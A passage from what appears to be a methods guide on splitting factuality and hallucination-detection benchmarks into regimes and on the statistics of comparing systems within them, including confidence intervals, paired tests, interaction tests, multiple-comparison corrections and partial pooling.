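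Partitioning by subject is worth the trouble because the best method for detecting errors can change with the subject. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) compares statistics computed from a model's internal states to detect its errors. On the most severe errors, Hidden Score and Matrix Entropy did best in mathematics, each with an AUROC of 0.92, while Attention Score did best in history (0.75) and counting (0.65).

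To test the effect of input type, an evaluator can rewrite a table as sentences and check the same claims against both versions. This is cleaner than comparing the tables and prose already in a benchmark because the facts stay the same, so a difference in score comes from the format or the conversion.

Items can also be split by the state of the evidence. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tested three models on 50 questions, ten in each of five regimes. In four regimes, the documents supplied with a question contained the answer, lacked it, contradicted each other, or covered the right topic without the answer. In the fifth, the question was unanswerable and the prompt demanded a confident reply. One of the safeguards tested was a gate that blocks an answer when three signals are weak on average: agreement between repeated answers, stability when the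 question is reworded, and shared words with the documents. With GPT-4o-mini, the gate let through ten unsupported answers, seven of them in the regime with contradictory documents. The overall error rate of 20% doesn't show this concentration. The model had picked one document and repeated its answer consistently, so the signals were strong.

The datasets in LLM-AggreFact differ so much in document length that separating short documents from long ones would largely reproduce the division by dataset. Splitting each dataset at its own median length avoids most of this problem.

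Badhe and colleagues' survey describes errors on rare and local facts, which is why rarity matters. The evaluator needs a measure of rarity that does not depend on the models under test, such as how often people look a subject up. Items should likewise be split by calendar date, so that the groups are the same for every model. If they were split by training cut-off, an event from last spring could fall before the cut-off for one model and after it for another.

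Splitting items by error type usually does not give a partition. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) covers five types: contradictions of real-world facts, unverifiable claims, conflicts with the supplied source, contradictions within a response, and violations of instructions. One response can contain several, so the study treats each type as a separate yes-or-no task, and a response that counts as clean for one type may contain an error of another. Correct items have no errors to classify, so all the error types have to share one set of correct items.

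### Rules for a sound partition

Every item should fall in exactly one regime. A legal claim about a hospital could count as law or medicine, so the definitions need an order of precedence, and items that fit nowhere else need a regime of their own. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of machine-written summaries, uses such an order for its error labels. When an annotator gives passages of one summary different labels, the summary as a whole gets the worst of them.

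Even when labels are exclusive, changing the assignment rule between datasets makes results harder to compare. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) assigns each hallucination to one regime according to its apparent cause, but the rules and test questions differ between benchmarks. The paper therefore warns that the regimes' shares are not strictly comparable across benchmarks.

An item's regime should depend on the item itself, not on the outputs of the systems being compared. A question's topic or a document's length, for example, is the same for every system. If the regimes were instead "short answers" and "long answers", each system would have its own set of items in each regime, which makes a full reversal possible, as in the example with refusals.

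Each regime also needs enough items of each class that the metric compares. In Hintsanen's study, one question changes a regime's score by ten percentage points, and four of the five regimes contain only questions on which the model should abstain. A program that always abstained would score 100% in those four regimes and 80% overall, which is what the gate scored with GPT-4o-mini. Balanced accuracy and AUROC are undefined for a regime with only one class. The next section covers the statistical question of how many items are enough, but it is easy to count the right and wrong items in each regime before running any system.

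Finally, someone has to measure how often items are assigned to the wrong regime, because these mistakes distort small regimes most. In a hypothetical benchmark with 900 news claims and 100 legal claims, a classifier puts 5% of each in the wrong regime. The regime labelled "legal" then holds 95 legal claims and 45 news claims, so about a third of it is news. If a verifier judges 90% of news claims and 50% of legal claims correctly, its measured accuracy on "legal" claims will be about 63%, and the measured gap between the two regimes will be about 27 points instead of 40.

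This calculation assumes that the misplaced claims are typical of their true regime. If the classifier recognises legal claims only when they are full of technical terms, and those claims are the hardest, the measured gap could be too large instead. A hand-labelled random sample from each assigned regime gives the error rate and shows which claims the classifier misplaces.

People make assignment errors too, especially where the boundaries between categories are unclear. Bao and colleagues measured agreement between their annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.68 with the labels reduced to two classes and 0.58 with a third class for questionable cases. In the first round, before the annotators discussed their differences, alpha was sometimes as low as 0.

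### Letting an algorithm find the regimes

Automatic slice discovery looks for groups of items that no recorded property defines. *Domino* (2022) defines a slice discovery method as a procedure that takes a trained model and a labelled dataset and returns a set of slicing functions, each of which determines whether an item belongs to a particular slice. Under this definition an item may belong to more than one slice or to none, so the output need not be a partition.

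The method from that paper, also called DOMINO, clusters items by both their content and the tested model's behavior on them. Bissoto and colleagues used a version of it to find the groups of chest X-rays with accuracy below 60%. They fitted the groups on one set of images and then assigned the images of a separate test set to them. On photographs of skin lesions, the same procedure found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions on which the model's accuracy was 5%, because it called nearly all the benign ones malignant. The method assigns images using the model's predictions but not the true labels, so it may have found this group partly by collecting false alarms. The group can help someone fix the model, but it would be a poor regime for comparing the model with another.

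Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, keep the grouping separate from the scores. Their method works in four steps:

1. A language model names the capability that each item requires.
2. Another model converts these names into vectors.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the items into groups, then divides each group again, until it has built a tree.
4. A language model describes each group in words.

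The method then measures the tested model's accuracy in each group and uses a binomial test to flag groups where accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements and 49.1% on geometry that requires trigonometry. The tree depends only on the items, so the same tree can be used for any number of systems. The list of flagged groups depends on the scores, and Zeng and colleagues check it on a separate test set.

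Fresh data are necessary because a search through many groups will find some that look bad even if none are. Imagine a system that has an 80% chance of answering any item correctly, and divide its answers at random into 40 groups of 25. The worst group has about an even chance of scoring 60% or lower, but we should expect that group to score 80% on 25 new items of the same kind. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) also notes that many slices of small samples look weak by chance, and it adds statistical controls for false discoveries. Zeng and colleagues do not correct their tests for the number of groups, so their separate test set is even more important.

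The second, less obvious problem is that a discovered slice may contain real failures that share a visible feature unrelated to the failures. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how often this misleads people. They ran DOMINO and a similar algorithm, PlaneSpot, on a model that detects objects in photographs. Fifteen students with some training in machine learning looked at the slices and described where they thought the model did badly. As a baseline, they also looked at random samples of the model's errors. The researchers then collected images that fitted each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. A description counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points below the model's accuracy on that type of object.

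| Source of the images | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| DOMINO | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |
| All | 51% |

The percentages are based on the 136 of 180 descriptions for which the researchers found at least 15 matching images. Only the difference between DOMINO and the random errors was statistically significant. Descriptions of slices that looked coherent were no more often correct. When at least 15 of the 20 displayed images fitted a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the slices from the two algorithms. Three students saw each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices.

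The reason, Johnson and colleagues suggest, is that the algorithms look for groups with many errors. Among photographs of trains in snow, for example, they tend to pick the failures and leave out the successes. The resulting slice suggests that the model has trouble with snow, even if it does as well on snowy scenes as on any others. The study used photographs and students, so its percentages may not carry over to text, but a search for errors will favour such slices in any medium.

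*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) treats slice discovery as a way to generate hypotheses. To test one, its SemSlicer tool takes a criterion stated in words and searches for all the items that meet it, including those the model got right. For a factuality benchmark, this means defining the discovered group in writing, assigning new items by that definition, and only then scoring them.

### Why the partition has to come first

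Someone who has already seen the scores can choose a partition to suit a conclusion. In *The Inverse Simpson Paradox (How to win without overtly cheating)*, Percus and Percus (2018) reverse Simpson's paradox, which starts with groups and merges them. They start with merged data in which A beats B and look for a way to divide it into two parts so that B beats A in both. Such a division always exists as long as A's results and B's results are separate pools that can be divided in different proportions.

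The algebra is short. Let P_A and P_B be the overall success rates, with P_A larger. Pick a rate λ below P_B and a rate μ above P_A, and move into the first part

α = (μ − P_A) / (μ − λ) of A's results, and β = (μ − P_B) / (μ − λ) of B's,

choosing successes and failures so that each share has a success rate of λ. What remains of each pool then has a success rate of μ. If A succeeds in 900 of 1,000 cases and B in 800 of 1,000, then λ = 50% and μ = 100% give α = 20% and β = 40%. A and B now tie at 50% in the first part and at 100% in the second, and A's ten-point lead has disappeared. Changing the proportions a little further puts B ahead in both.

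Percus and Percus give an example with those same totals, in which the parts are patients who arrive at two hospitals in good or poor condition:

| | Good condition | Poor condition | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 870 of 900 recover (96.7%) | 30 of 100 (30.0%) | 900 of 1,000 (90%) |
| Hospital B | 590 of 600 recover (98.3%) | 210 of 400 (52.5%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |

If doctors recorded each patient's condition on arrival, the split is legitimate and Hospital B is the better choice for both kinds of patient. But "good condition" is vague, and an analyst who knew which patients had recovered could define it to produce this table. The table would look the same in either case, so judging the split requires knowing when someone set the criterion and what that person knew at the time.

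Percus and Percus also describe an honest use of partitioning, in which the data came from separate sources. In their simplified version of a well-known dispute over admissions at Berkeley, a university admitted 41 of 100 men and 29 of 100 women. It had two departments, which existed before anyone counted the admissions. Each admitted men and women at the same rate, 20% in one and 50% in the other, but more women than men applied to the stricter one.

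In a benchmark, the full reversal is possible when regimes depend on the systems' outputs, because each system then has its own pool. It is impossible for plain accuracy when both systems answer the same items and the regimes depend only on the items, as the proof about plain means shows. Even then, a partition built after scoring can mislead badly. In an invented test of 1,000 items, only A is right on 80, only B is right on 60, and on the other 860 the two systems are both right or both wrong. A leads by 2 points. Now put the 60 items that only B got right into a regime with 240 of the 860:

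| | Regime 1 (300 items) | Regime 2 (700 items) | Pooled | Macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minus B (points) | −20 | +11.4 | +2 | −4.3 |

B now has a 20-point lead in one regime and leads on the macro average. With ten regimes of 100 items, putting all of A's 80 wins in one regime and spreading B's 60 over the other nine would give B the lead in nine of the ten, though whoever chose this partition would still have to find a description that fits the groups.

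Few evaluators would do this deliberately. More often, they try several keys, notice that one gives an interesting table, and publish that one. Writing and dating the definitions before scoring anything prevents this. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (2021) recommends that evaluators document their choices and reasons, since some of the choices influence the results. A key that someone thinks of only after seeing the scores may still be good, but it needs to be tested on new items, just as a discovered slice does.

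### Hard subsets

A hard subset contains items that systems tend to get wrong, whatever their subject or format. It is useful when most items have become too easy to separate good systems from better ones. But membership in the subset depends on the outputs of some systems, which breaks the rule about assignment, so comparisons on it need special care.

FaithBench is the clearest example among verifiers. Bao and colleagues took summaries from Vectara's public leaderboard, keeping only those by ten language models from eight families. To focus annotation on difficult cases, they ran five detectors: True-NLI, TrueTeacher, HHEM-2.1-Open, and GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. A summary counted as challenging if the detectors disagreed about it. Each source passage had ten summaries, one from each model, and the team kept 115 passages with at least seven challenging summaries. Removing passages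 with noisy text left 66 passages and 660 summaries, which eleven annotators labelled.

The team then scored twelve detectors, including the five that had selected the summaries, and counted a summary as hallucinated if its label was "unwanted" or "questionable":

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Used to select? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 57.7% | No |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | Yes |
| HHEM-2.1 | 55.7% | No |
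| MiniCheck-Roberta-L | 55.0% | No |
| MiniCheck-Deberta-L | 55.0% | No |
| TrueTeacher | 54.2% | Yes |
| GPT-4 | 53.5% | No |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 51.4% | Yes |
| True-NLI | 50.6% | Yes |
| MiniCheck-Flan-T5-L | 50.5% | No |
| HHEM-1 | 49.0% | No |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.9% | Yes |

All the scores are near 50%, which is what a detector would get by guessing. Much of this follows from how the summaries were selected, though Bao and colleagues take it as a sign of how demanding the benchmark is. The selection removed the summaries that all five detectors judged correctly, and whenever the five disagree on a yes-or-no question, at least one of them is wrong.

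We can calculate the size of this effect for five hypothetical detectors that are each right 80% of the time and make errors independently. All five are right on 33% of items and all are wrong on 0.03%. They disagree on the remaining 67%, where each is right only 70% of the time. On items with a three-to-two split, each is right only 56% of the time. A sixth detector with the same accuracy and independent errors would still be right 80% of the time on either subset. It would appear far better than the other five only because its answers were not used to select the items.

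Many of the same items are difficult for different real detectors, so a detector that wasn't used to select the items also loses accuracy, though probably less. In FaithBench, the five detectors used for selection average 51.5% and the other seven average 53.7%. This gap is consistent with a larger loss for the five but does not establish it, because the detectors also differ in quality and GPT-4o came second despite being one of the five. Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings of detectors and language models hold only for challenging samples.

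Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) give stronger evidence in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, because they repeated the selection with 18 different models. They used AFLite, an algorithm that trains simple classifiers on a model's internal representations and removes the items these classifiers usually get right. They filtered four datasets, two on whether one sentence follows from another and two on common sense. On the unfiltered version of MNLI, one of the first pair, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, where guessing among the three possible answers would give 33%.

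The order of the models changed with the choice of filtering model. Nearly every model dropped several places when the filter used the same pretrained model, and none rose. Filtering also tended to keep items with doubtful labels. Five people had labelled each item, and they agreed less on the remaining items when the filtering model was stronger. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. A low score on a hard subset may therefore reflect problems with the labels as much as weaknesses in the systems.

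One remedy is to select the items for scoring a system using only other systems' results. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) does something similar for groups of failures. It clusters test questions mainly by which of 18 models fail them, and 87% of the clusters contain questions from more than one benchmark. Saban then leaves out one model at a time, rebuilds the clusters from the other 17, and tests whether they help find the omitted model's weaknesses. With 50 questions spread over the clusters, the estimated order of the model's weaknesses had a correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.81 with the true order, compared with 0.64 for questions spread over the source benchmarks and 0.34 for random questions. With 500 questions, the source benchmarks did slightly better than the clusters, at 0.85 against 0.82. The exclusion of the omitted model is not quite complete, because an initial filter kept only questions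 that at least one of four leading models failed, and those four are among the 18.

### Regimes that depend on the model's own errors

*The Detectability Gap* also defines its regimes from model outputs, separating Ghost (repeated) errors from Flickering (varying) ones. Darshan and colleagues tested two diffusion models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, which produce text by gradually filling in a masked sequence, and two models that produce one word-piece at a time, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used between 200 and 1,050 questions per model and dataset, drawn from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and PopQA.

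A question counted as a hallucination if none of the model's three answers contained the accepted one. A program then compared the wording of the answers and labeled the error a Ghost if at least two matched, or Flickering if all three differed. When asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, a model answered "baseball" three times. The correct answer is football, so the error was a Ghost. When asked who composed "The Mission", it answered "various", "James Horner" and "The Doors", so the error was Flickering.

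Detecting errors by disagreement between answers gave AUROCs of 0.34 to 0.55 on Ghosts and 0.80 to 0.96 on Flickering errors. This raw gap is partly circular because agreement between answers also defines the regimes, and the measure used to define them had a correlation of −0.94 to −1.00 with the disagreement score. Darshan and colleagues therefore treat the raw gap as a description of what agreement-based detectors miss, not as evidence that repeated errors are harder to detect in general.

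*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls the general form of this problem circular analysis, or "double dipping", in which researchers use the same data to form groups and to test for differences between them. In its example, researchers find no overall change in some neurons' activity after a treatment. They then split the neurons by their activity before the treatment and find that the less active ones became more active. Some of those neurons had low readings at first by chance, so a rise was likely even if the treatment did nothing.

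Darshan and colleagues ran several checks to see how much of the gap remains when the detector and the regimes have less in common:

| Check | Gap in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Raw disagreement between short answers | 0.35 to 0.46 |
| Lexical: differences in wording between full responses | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Semantic: differences in meaning between full responses | 0.08 to 0.26 |
| Signals from within a single response, LLaDA | 0.09 to 0.12 |
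| Signals from within a single response, Dream | 0.04 to 0.16 |

In all twelve combinations of model and dataset, the 95% intervals around the lexical and semantic gaps excluded zero. But these measures use the same three responses that determined the regimes, and responses with matching answers are likely to resemble each other in other ways. The signals in the last two rows avoid this problem because they come from within a single response. They use the order in which a diffusion model fixes its words and its confidence as it does so. The gap was statistically significant on all three datasets for LLaDA but only on PopQA for Dream. With these signals, the AUROC on Ghosts rose to between 0.60 and 0.79, so repeated errors are harder to detect but can still be detected better than chance.

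A further check used 18 responses from LLaDA to each of 50 questions per dataset. Nine responses determined the regime and the other nine provided the detector's score, and the researchers repeated this with 50 random divisions. The lexical and semantic gaps averaged 0.31 and 0.29 on TriviaQA and 0.14 and 0.08 on HotpotQA. On PopQA they were only 0.07 and 0.02, and the semantic gap was positive in 76% of the divisions. This is the most direct test of the circularity, and it supports the gap on two of the three datasets, though it covers one model and few questions.

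The size of the regimes is much less certain than the direction of the gap. Ghosts made up anywhere from 16% of a model's errors (Dream on PopQA) to 77% (LLaDA on TriviaQA). The shares also depend on the rule for deciding that two answers match. In a second version, two answers matched only if a language model judged that each implied the other. Between 15% and 47% of the errors changed regime:

| Model | Ghost share, matching words | Ghost share, mutual implication |
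|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 65–77% | 20–44% |
| Dream 7B | 16–30% | 7–20% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59–77% | 23–42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62–67% | 37–56% |

Both gaps stayed positive in all twelve combinations under the stricter rule. The order of the models by Ghost share partly changed, although Darshan and colleagues say it stayed the same. Dream has the smallest share on every dataset under either rule, but on PopQA, LLaDA goes from the largest share to the second smallest.

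A question's regime also depends on the model. LLaDA and Dream both hallucinated on 347 of the questions they shared. Of these, 181 were Ghosts for LLaDA and Flickering for Dream, 17 were the reverse, and only 67 were Ghosts for both. When asked for Dickens's last, unfinished novel, LLaDA answered *Bleak House* three times, while Dream gave three different wrong titles. "Performance on Ghosts" therefore refers to different questions for different models, and comparing models on it can produce the same reversal that appeared in the TriviaQA figures for Llama and Dream. The split is more useful to someone who runs a single model. By either matching rule, at least 44% of LLaDA's errors on TriviaQA are Ghosts, and asking those questions again will usually produce the same wrong answers.

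## Telling a real difference between regimes from noise

Splitting a benchmark leaves fewer claims in each part. An evaluator who draws 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact's eleven datasets has only 45 from each, and large gaps between scores can appear by chance in samples that small. Before believing a regime's result, we need to know how large a gap chance alone could produce.

### The interval around one score

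If a system gets a share p of n independent items right, the standard error of that accuracy is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. The interval is then a range of plausible values for the accuracy on that larger set.

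With 45 items and an accuracy of 75%, the standard error is 6.5 points and the 95% confidence interval is ±12.7 points, or roughly 62% to 88%. An interval of ±5 points needs about 290 items, and ±3 points needs about 800. Halving the width takes four times as many items.

This formula relies on a normal approximation, which works badly for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of 100 questions and found that its 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a system gets all 45 items right, the formula gives an interval of zero width. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

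[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The Wilson interval for 34 right out of 45 runs from 61% to 86%, and for 45 out of 45 it runs from 92% to 100%.

A popular alternative is the bootstrap, which redraws the items with replacement thousands of times and records how much the score varies. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were also too narrow on small samples. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) advises against using them for fewer than 100 items, and Arawjo's software, evalstats, reports no statistics for fewer than 15.

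A large benchmark has these problems too. Bowyer and colleagues point out that its sub-tasks are not random draws from one population, so each needs its own analysis with its own sample size.

### Two systems on the same items

When two systems answer the same items, checking whether their separate intervals overlap wastes information. Both systems tend to find the same items hard, and comparing them item by item removes that shared variation. Suppose A and B answer 200 questions in one regime, with these invented results:

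| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 124 | 26 |
| A wrong | 12 | 38 |

A's accuracy is 75% and B's is 68%. Let b be the number of items that only A gets right and c the number that only B gets right. Miller's formula for a paired difference then reduces, apart from a negligible correction, to

gap = (b − c) / n

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here b is 26 and c is 12, so the gap is 7 points. Its standard error is 3.0 points, and the interval runs from 1 to 13 points. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 4.5 points and an interval that includes zero.

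McNemar's test uses the same two counts. If the systems were equally accurate, each of the 38 disagreements would be as likely to favour A as B. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 26 to 12, in either direction, would then be 3.4%. A quick approximation compares (b − c)²/(b + c), here 5.2, with 3.84, the threshold for p = 0.05.

The 162 items on which both systems are right or both are wrong have no effect on the test. The p-value depends heavily on how many items the systems disagree on. If A alone had been right on 56 items and B alone on 42, the accuracies could still be 75% and 68%, but the p-value would be about 0.19.

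If two systems disagree on fewer than six items in a regime, the difference between them can't reach p < 0.05, because even a 5–0 split has a p-value of 0.06. An evaluator needs about 470 items in the regime to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point gap between systems that disagree on 15% of items.

### Scores that depend on the rarer class

Balanced accuracy gives half its weight to each class, however few items the class has. In Do Rosario and Atef's sample, RAGTruth has 41 supported claims and 4 unsupported ones, so one changed verdict moves the regime's score by 1.2 points on a supported claim and 12.5 points on an unsupported one. When they ran one verifier twice on these claims, its balanced accuracy was 79.0% in one run and 92.7% in the other, mainly because it wrongly accepted one unsupported claim in the lower-scoring run.

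If a₁ and a₀ are the accuracies on the two classes, and n₁ and n₀ their sizes, the standard error is

SE = ½ √(a₁(1 − a₁)/n₁ + a₀(1 − a₀)/n₀)

When the two accuracies are equal, a sample of n₁ supported and n₀ unsupported claims is as informative as 4n₁n₀/(n₁ + n₀) claims split evenly between the two classes. For 41 supported and 4 unsupported claims, that is about 15, and adding more supported claims could never raise it above 16. A minimum sample size such as Arawjo's 15 should therefore apply to the rarer class as well as to the whole regime.

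F1 has no such simple formula. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval built from four counts: correct flags, false flags, missed errors and correct acceptances. The procedure adds 1 to each count, draws thousands of plausible sets of proportions from the resulting Dirichlet distribution, and computes F1 for each set. The middle 95% of these F1 values is the interval. The same draws give an interval for balanced accuracy.

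### What a claim of reversal needs

If A significantly beats B on news but not on law, it does not follow that A's advantage is confined to news, because the legal regime may have too few examples to show a difference. *Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* describes the same mistake in cancer trials, where investigators find a significant benefit in one group of patients but not another and conclude that the treatment works only in the first.

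An interaction test directly compares the gap between A and B in one regime with the gap in another. In a second invented regime of 100 items, added to the earlier example, only A is right on 8 items and only B on 15, so B leads by 7 points with a standard error of 4.7. The gaps in the two regimes differ by 14 points, and the standard error of that difference is √(3.0² + 4.7²), or 5.6 points. Dividing the difference by its standard error gives z = 2.5 and p = 0.013, which is good evidence that A's advantage depends on the regime.

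With more regimes, the usual test measures how far each gap is from their average:

X² = Σ ((gᵣ − ḡ) / SEᵣ)²

Here gᵣ is the gap in regime r, and ḡ is the mean gap, weighted by 1/SEᵣ². For eleven regimes, X² must exceed 18.3 to reach p < 0.05.

Neither result establishes a reversal. Medical statisticians distinguish a quantitative interaction, in which one treatment is better everywhere but by varying amounts, from a qualitative interaction, or reversal, in which each treatment is better for some patients. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* adds that the choice of measure complicates interactions for yes-or-no outcomes. If system A scores 98% to system B's 96% in one regime and 70% to 60% in another, A's lead in percentage points is larger in the second regime (10 points against 2), but A avoids a larger share of B's errors in the first (half against a quarter). These measures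 always agree on which system is ahead, so whether an interaction is qualitative does not depend on which one is used.

The Gail–Simon test looks for qualitative interactions. Its null hypothesis is that one system is at least as good as the other in every regime. The calculation has three steps:

1. Divide each regime's gap by its standard error and square the result.
2. Add the squares for the regimes where A leads, and separately for those where B leads.
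3. Compare the smaller sum with a critical value, which at the 5% level is 2.71 for two regimes, 4.23 for three, 6.50 for five and 11.8 for eleven.

In the example, the sums are 5.3 for A and 2.2 for B. The smaller sum is below 2.71, and p is 0.07. We can be fairly confident that A's advantage varies, but less confident that B is better in the second regime. With two regimes, the test amounts to requiring a one-sided p-value below 0.05 in each regime, with the differences in opposite directions.

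If B leads in only one of eleven regimes, its lead there must be at least 3.4 standard errors for the test to find a reversal. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that the test has low power, so failing to find a reversal is weak evidence that none exists. Printing the interval around each regime's gap shows readers which reversals the data can't rule out.

A reversal is more convincing if the researchers predicted it. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) stated in advance that the ranking of RAG designs would change as the document collection grew, and specified a test for it. The design that led on small collections trailed by 13.7% in retrieval quality at 200,000 documents. Interactions also take a lot of data to estimate. A model with all 28 interactions between pairs of design choices would have needed 232 parameters,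 more than the 167 configurations they ran in the main experiment.

### Counting wins

Papers often summarise a split by counting the regimes each system wins. Two equally good systems tested on eleven regimes will normally split the wins, since each regime is close to a coin toss:

| Split of the wins | Probability if the systems are equal |
|---|---|
| 6–5 | 45% |
| 7–4 | 32% |
| 8–3 | 16% |
| 9–2 | 5% |
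| 10–1 or 11–0 | 1% |

Of Do Rosario and Atef's two systems, one did better on six datasets and the other on five. This is the most even split possible and is no evidence of specialisation. It does not rule specialisation out either, because a count ignores the size of the gaps.

But large gaps also occur by chance. Suppose two equally accurate systems disagree on 15% of items, and each of eleven regimes has 45 items. The standard error of each regime's gap is 5.8 points, and the largest of the eleven gaps will more likely than not be at least 11 points.

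### Many regimes, many tests

Testing eleven regimes at the 5% level gives two equal systems about a 43% chance of at least one "significant" difference (1 − 0.95¹¹). The usual remedies are:

- **Bonferroni correction.** Divide the threshold by the number of tests. With eleven tests, a p-value must be below 0.0045.
- **Holm correction.** Sort the p-values. Compare the smallest with 0.05/11, the next with 0.05/10, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. This gives the same protection as Bonferroni and never rejects fewer hypotheses.

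Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested all six pairs. At least one pair showed a false significant difference in 19% of the simulations, or 4% after Bonferroni correction. Among six real models tested on 1,497 questions, 5 of 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and 3 after it. One of those three narrowly missed the corrected threshold of 0.0033 in a second defensible analysis, with a p-value of 0.0034.

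The number of tests grows quickly when a study compares several models in each regime. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) asked four models to answer questions in 18 subjects while adopting different personas, and ran 720 McNemar tests on pairs of personas. Five were significant, and two remained so after Bonferroni correction within each group of personas. Readers need the total number of tests to interpret the five, because a 5% threshold can produce up to 36 false positives on average in 720 tests.

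Evaluators should decide which tests the multiple-comparisons correction will cover before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, they can make a result significant by counting fewer comparisons.

### Claims that share a document

All these formulas assume independent items, but factuality benchmarks often take several claims from one document. If a verifier misreads the document, it may get them all wrong together. Miller's remedy is a clustered standard error, which for a paired comparison is

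SE = (1/n) √( Σ_c ( Σ_{i in c} (dᵢ − d̄) )² )

where dᵢ is A's score minus B's on item i, d̄ is the mean of these differences, and c is a cluster, such as all claims about one document. Deviations in the same direction add up before squaring, so correlated items increase the standard error.

The adjustment for clustering can be large. Miller found that clustered standard errors for single scores on three real benchmarks were 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05 times the ordinary ones. A ratio of 3.05 means the score is about as precise as one from a ninth as many independent questions. The problem is worse for regimes than for whole benchmarks because regimes have fewer clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, even clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow on small samples, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters performed well.

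Errors in the labels are another source of false differences. If a language model judges the answers, and it is more lenient towards one system in legal questions than in news, more items will only make the false gap look more certain. Arawjo found that high agreement between the judge and people does not remove this risk, and that with many numeric measures of agreement the risk of a false positive is highest when agreement is "almost perfect". Prediction-powered inference corrects for it using a random subset that people have also labelled:

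corrected score = mean judge score on all items + mean of (human − judge) on the subset

To correct a regime's score, the subset has to come from that regime, and its size adds to the uncertainty.

### Partial pooling

An evaluator with many small regimes can trust each regime's raw score, which is noisy, or use the overall average for all of them, which ignores real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each score towards the average, and moves the noisiest scores furthest. Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024), in *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, use

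estimate = w × raw score + (1 − w) × predicted score, with w = A / (A + σ²)

Here σ² is the sampling variance of the raw score, and A is the variance of the regimes' true scores around their predictions. The simplest prediction is the overall mean, but Fogliato and colleagues use a regression on the topic and the model. They estimate A by averaging (raw − predicted)² − σ² over all regimes, and set it to zero if the result is negative.

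Suppose a system averages 75%, and regimes' true accuracies typically differ from that by 10 points, so the variance between regimes, A, is 0.01. If a regime with 15 items has a raw score of 40%, its sampling variance is 0.4 × 0.6 / 15 = 0.016. The weight on its raw score, w, is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.016) = 0.38, with the rest on the overall average, so the estimate is 62%. With 600 items and the same raw score, w would be 0.96 and the estimate 41%.

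On a range of question sets, this method had a mean squared error about 30% lower than the raw scores, and its intervals were about 20% narrower. However, those sets had from 40 to more than 200 subgroups, and eleven regimes give a much poorer estimate of A.

When a small regime really is much worse than the others, partial pooling also makes its failure look milder, which works against the purpose of the split. Publishing the raw score and item count next to the pooled estimate helps, as does pooling only similar regimes. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, shares information between the subdomains of one domain but not between domains.

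Mixed models apply the same idea to a whole table of results, with separate terms for systems, regimes and individual questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, recommends explicit models of this kind for AI benchmarks. The question term is essential when comparing systems. Mandujano Reyes first fitted a model with terms for subjects but not questions, and its standard errors were about as large as if each system had answered different questions.

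### The worst regime

As with discovered slices, the lowest score in a table is usually low partly by chance. If a system's true accuracy is 75% in all eleven regimes, and each regime has 45 items, the lowest score will average about 65%.

An ordinary 95% interval around the lowest score doesn't account for the score having been picked because it was the lowest. One correction is to widen all the intervals so that the 95% applies to them jointly, which for eleven regimes means using 2.84 standard errors instead of 1.96. The interval around 65% would then be about ±20 points and would include 75%. Another is to choose the worst regime using half the items and measure its score on the other half. Partial pooling also reduces the bias, since it pulls extreme scores towards the mean.

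A result tends to be inflated when the same data is used to select it and to measure it. This applies to the best regime, the largest gap between two systems, and any tuned setting. In tests by Do Rosario and Atef, accuracy was 1.72 points higher when the cut-off was chosen on the claims being scored than when it was chosen on separate claims.

### HalluScan's five hallucinations

*HalluScan* shows several of these problems in one published result. It tested six hallucination detectors on answers from four small open models, with 50 questions in each of three domains. One detector, Self-Consistency, samples five answers to a question and measures how much they disagree. It scored an AUROC of 0.932 in the commonsense domain, the highest of any detector in any domain, with a bootstrap interval of 0.883 to 0.976.

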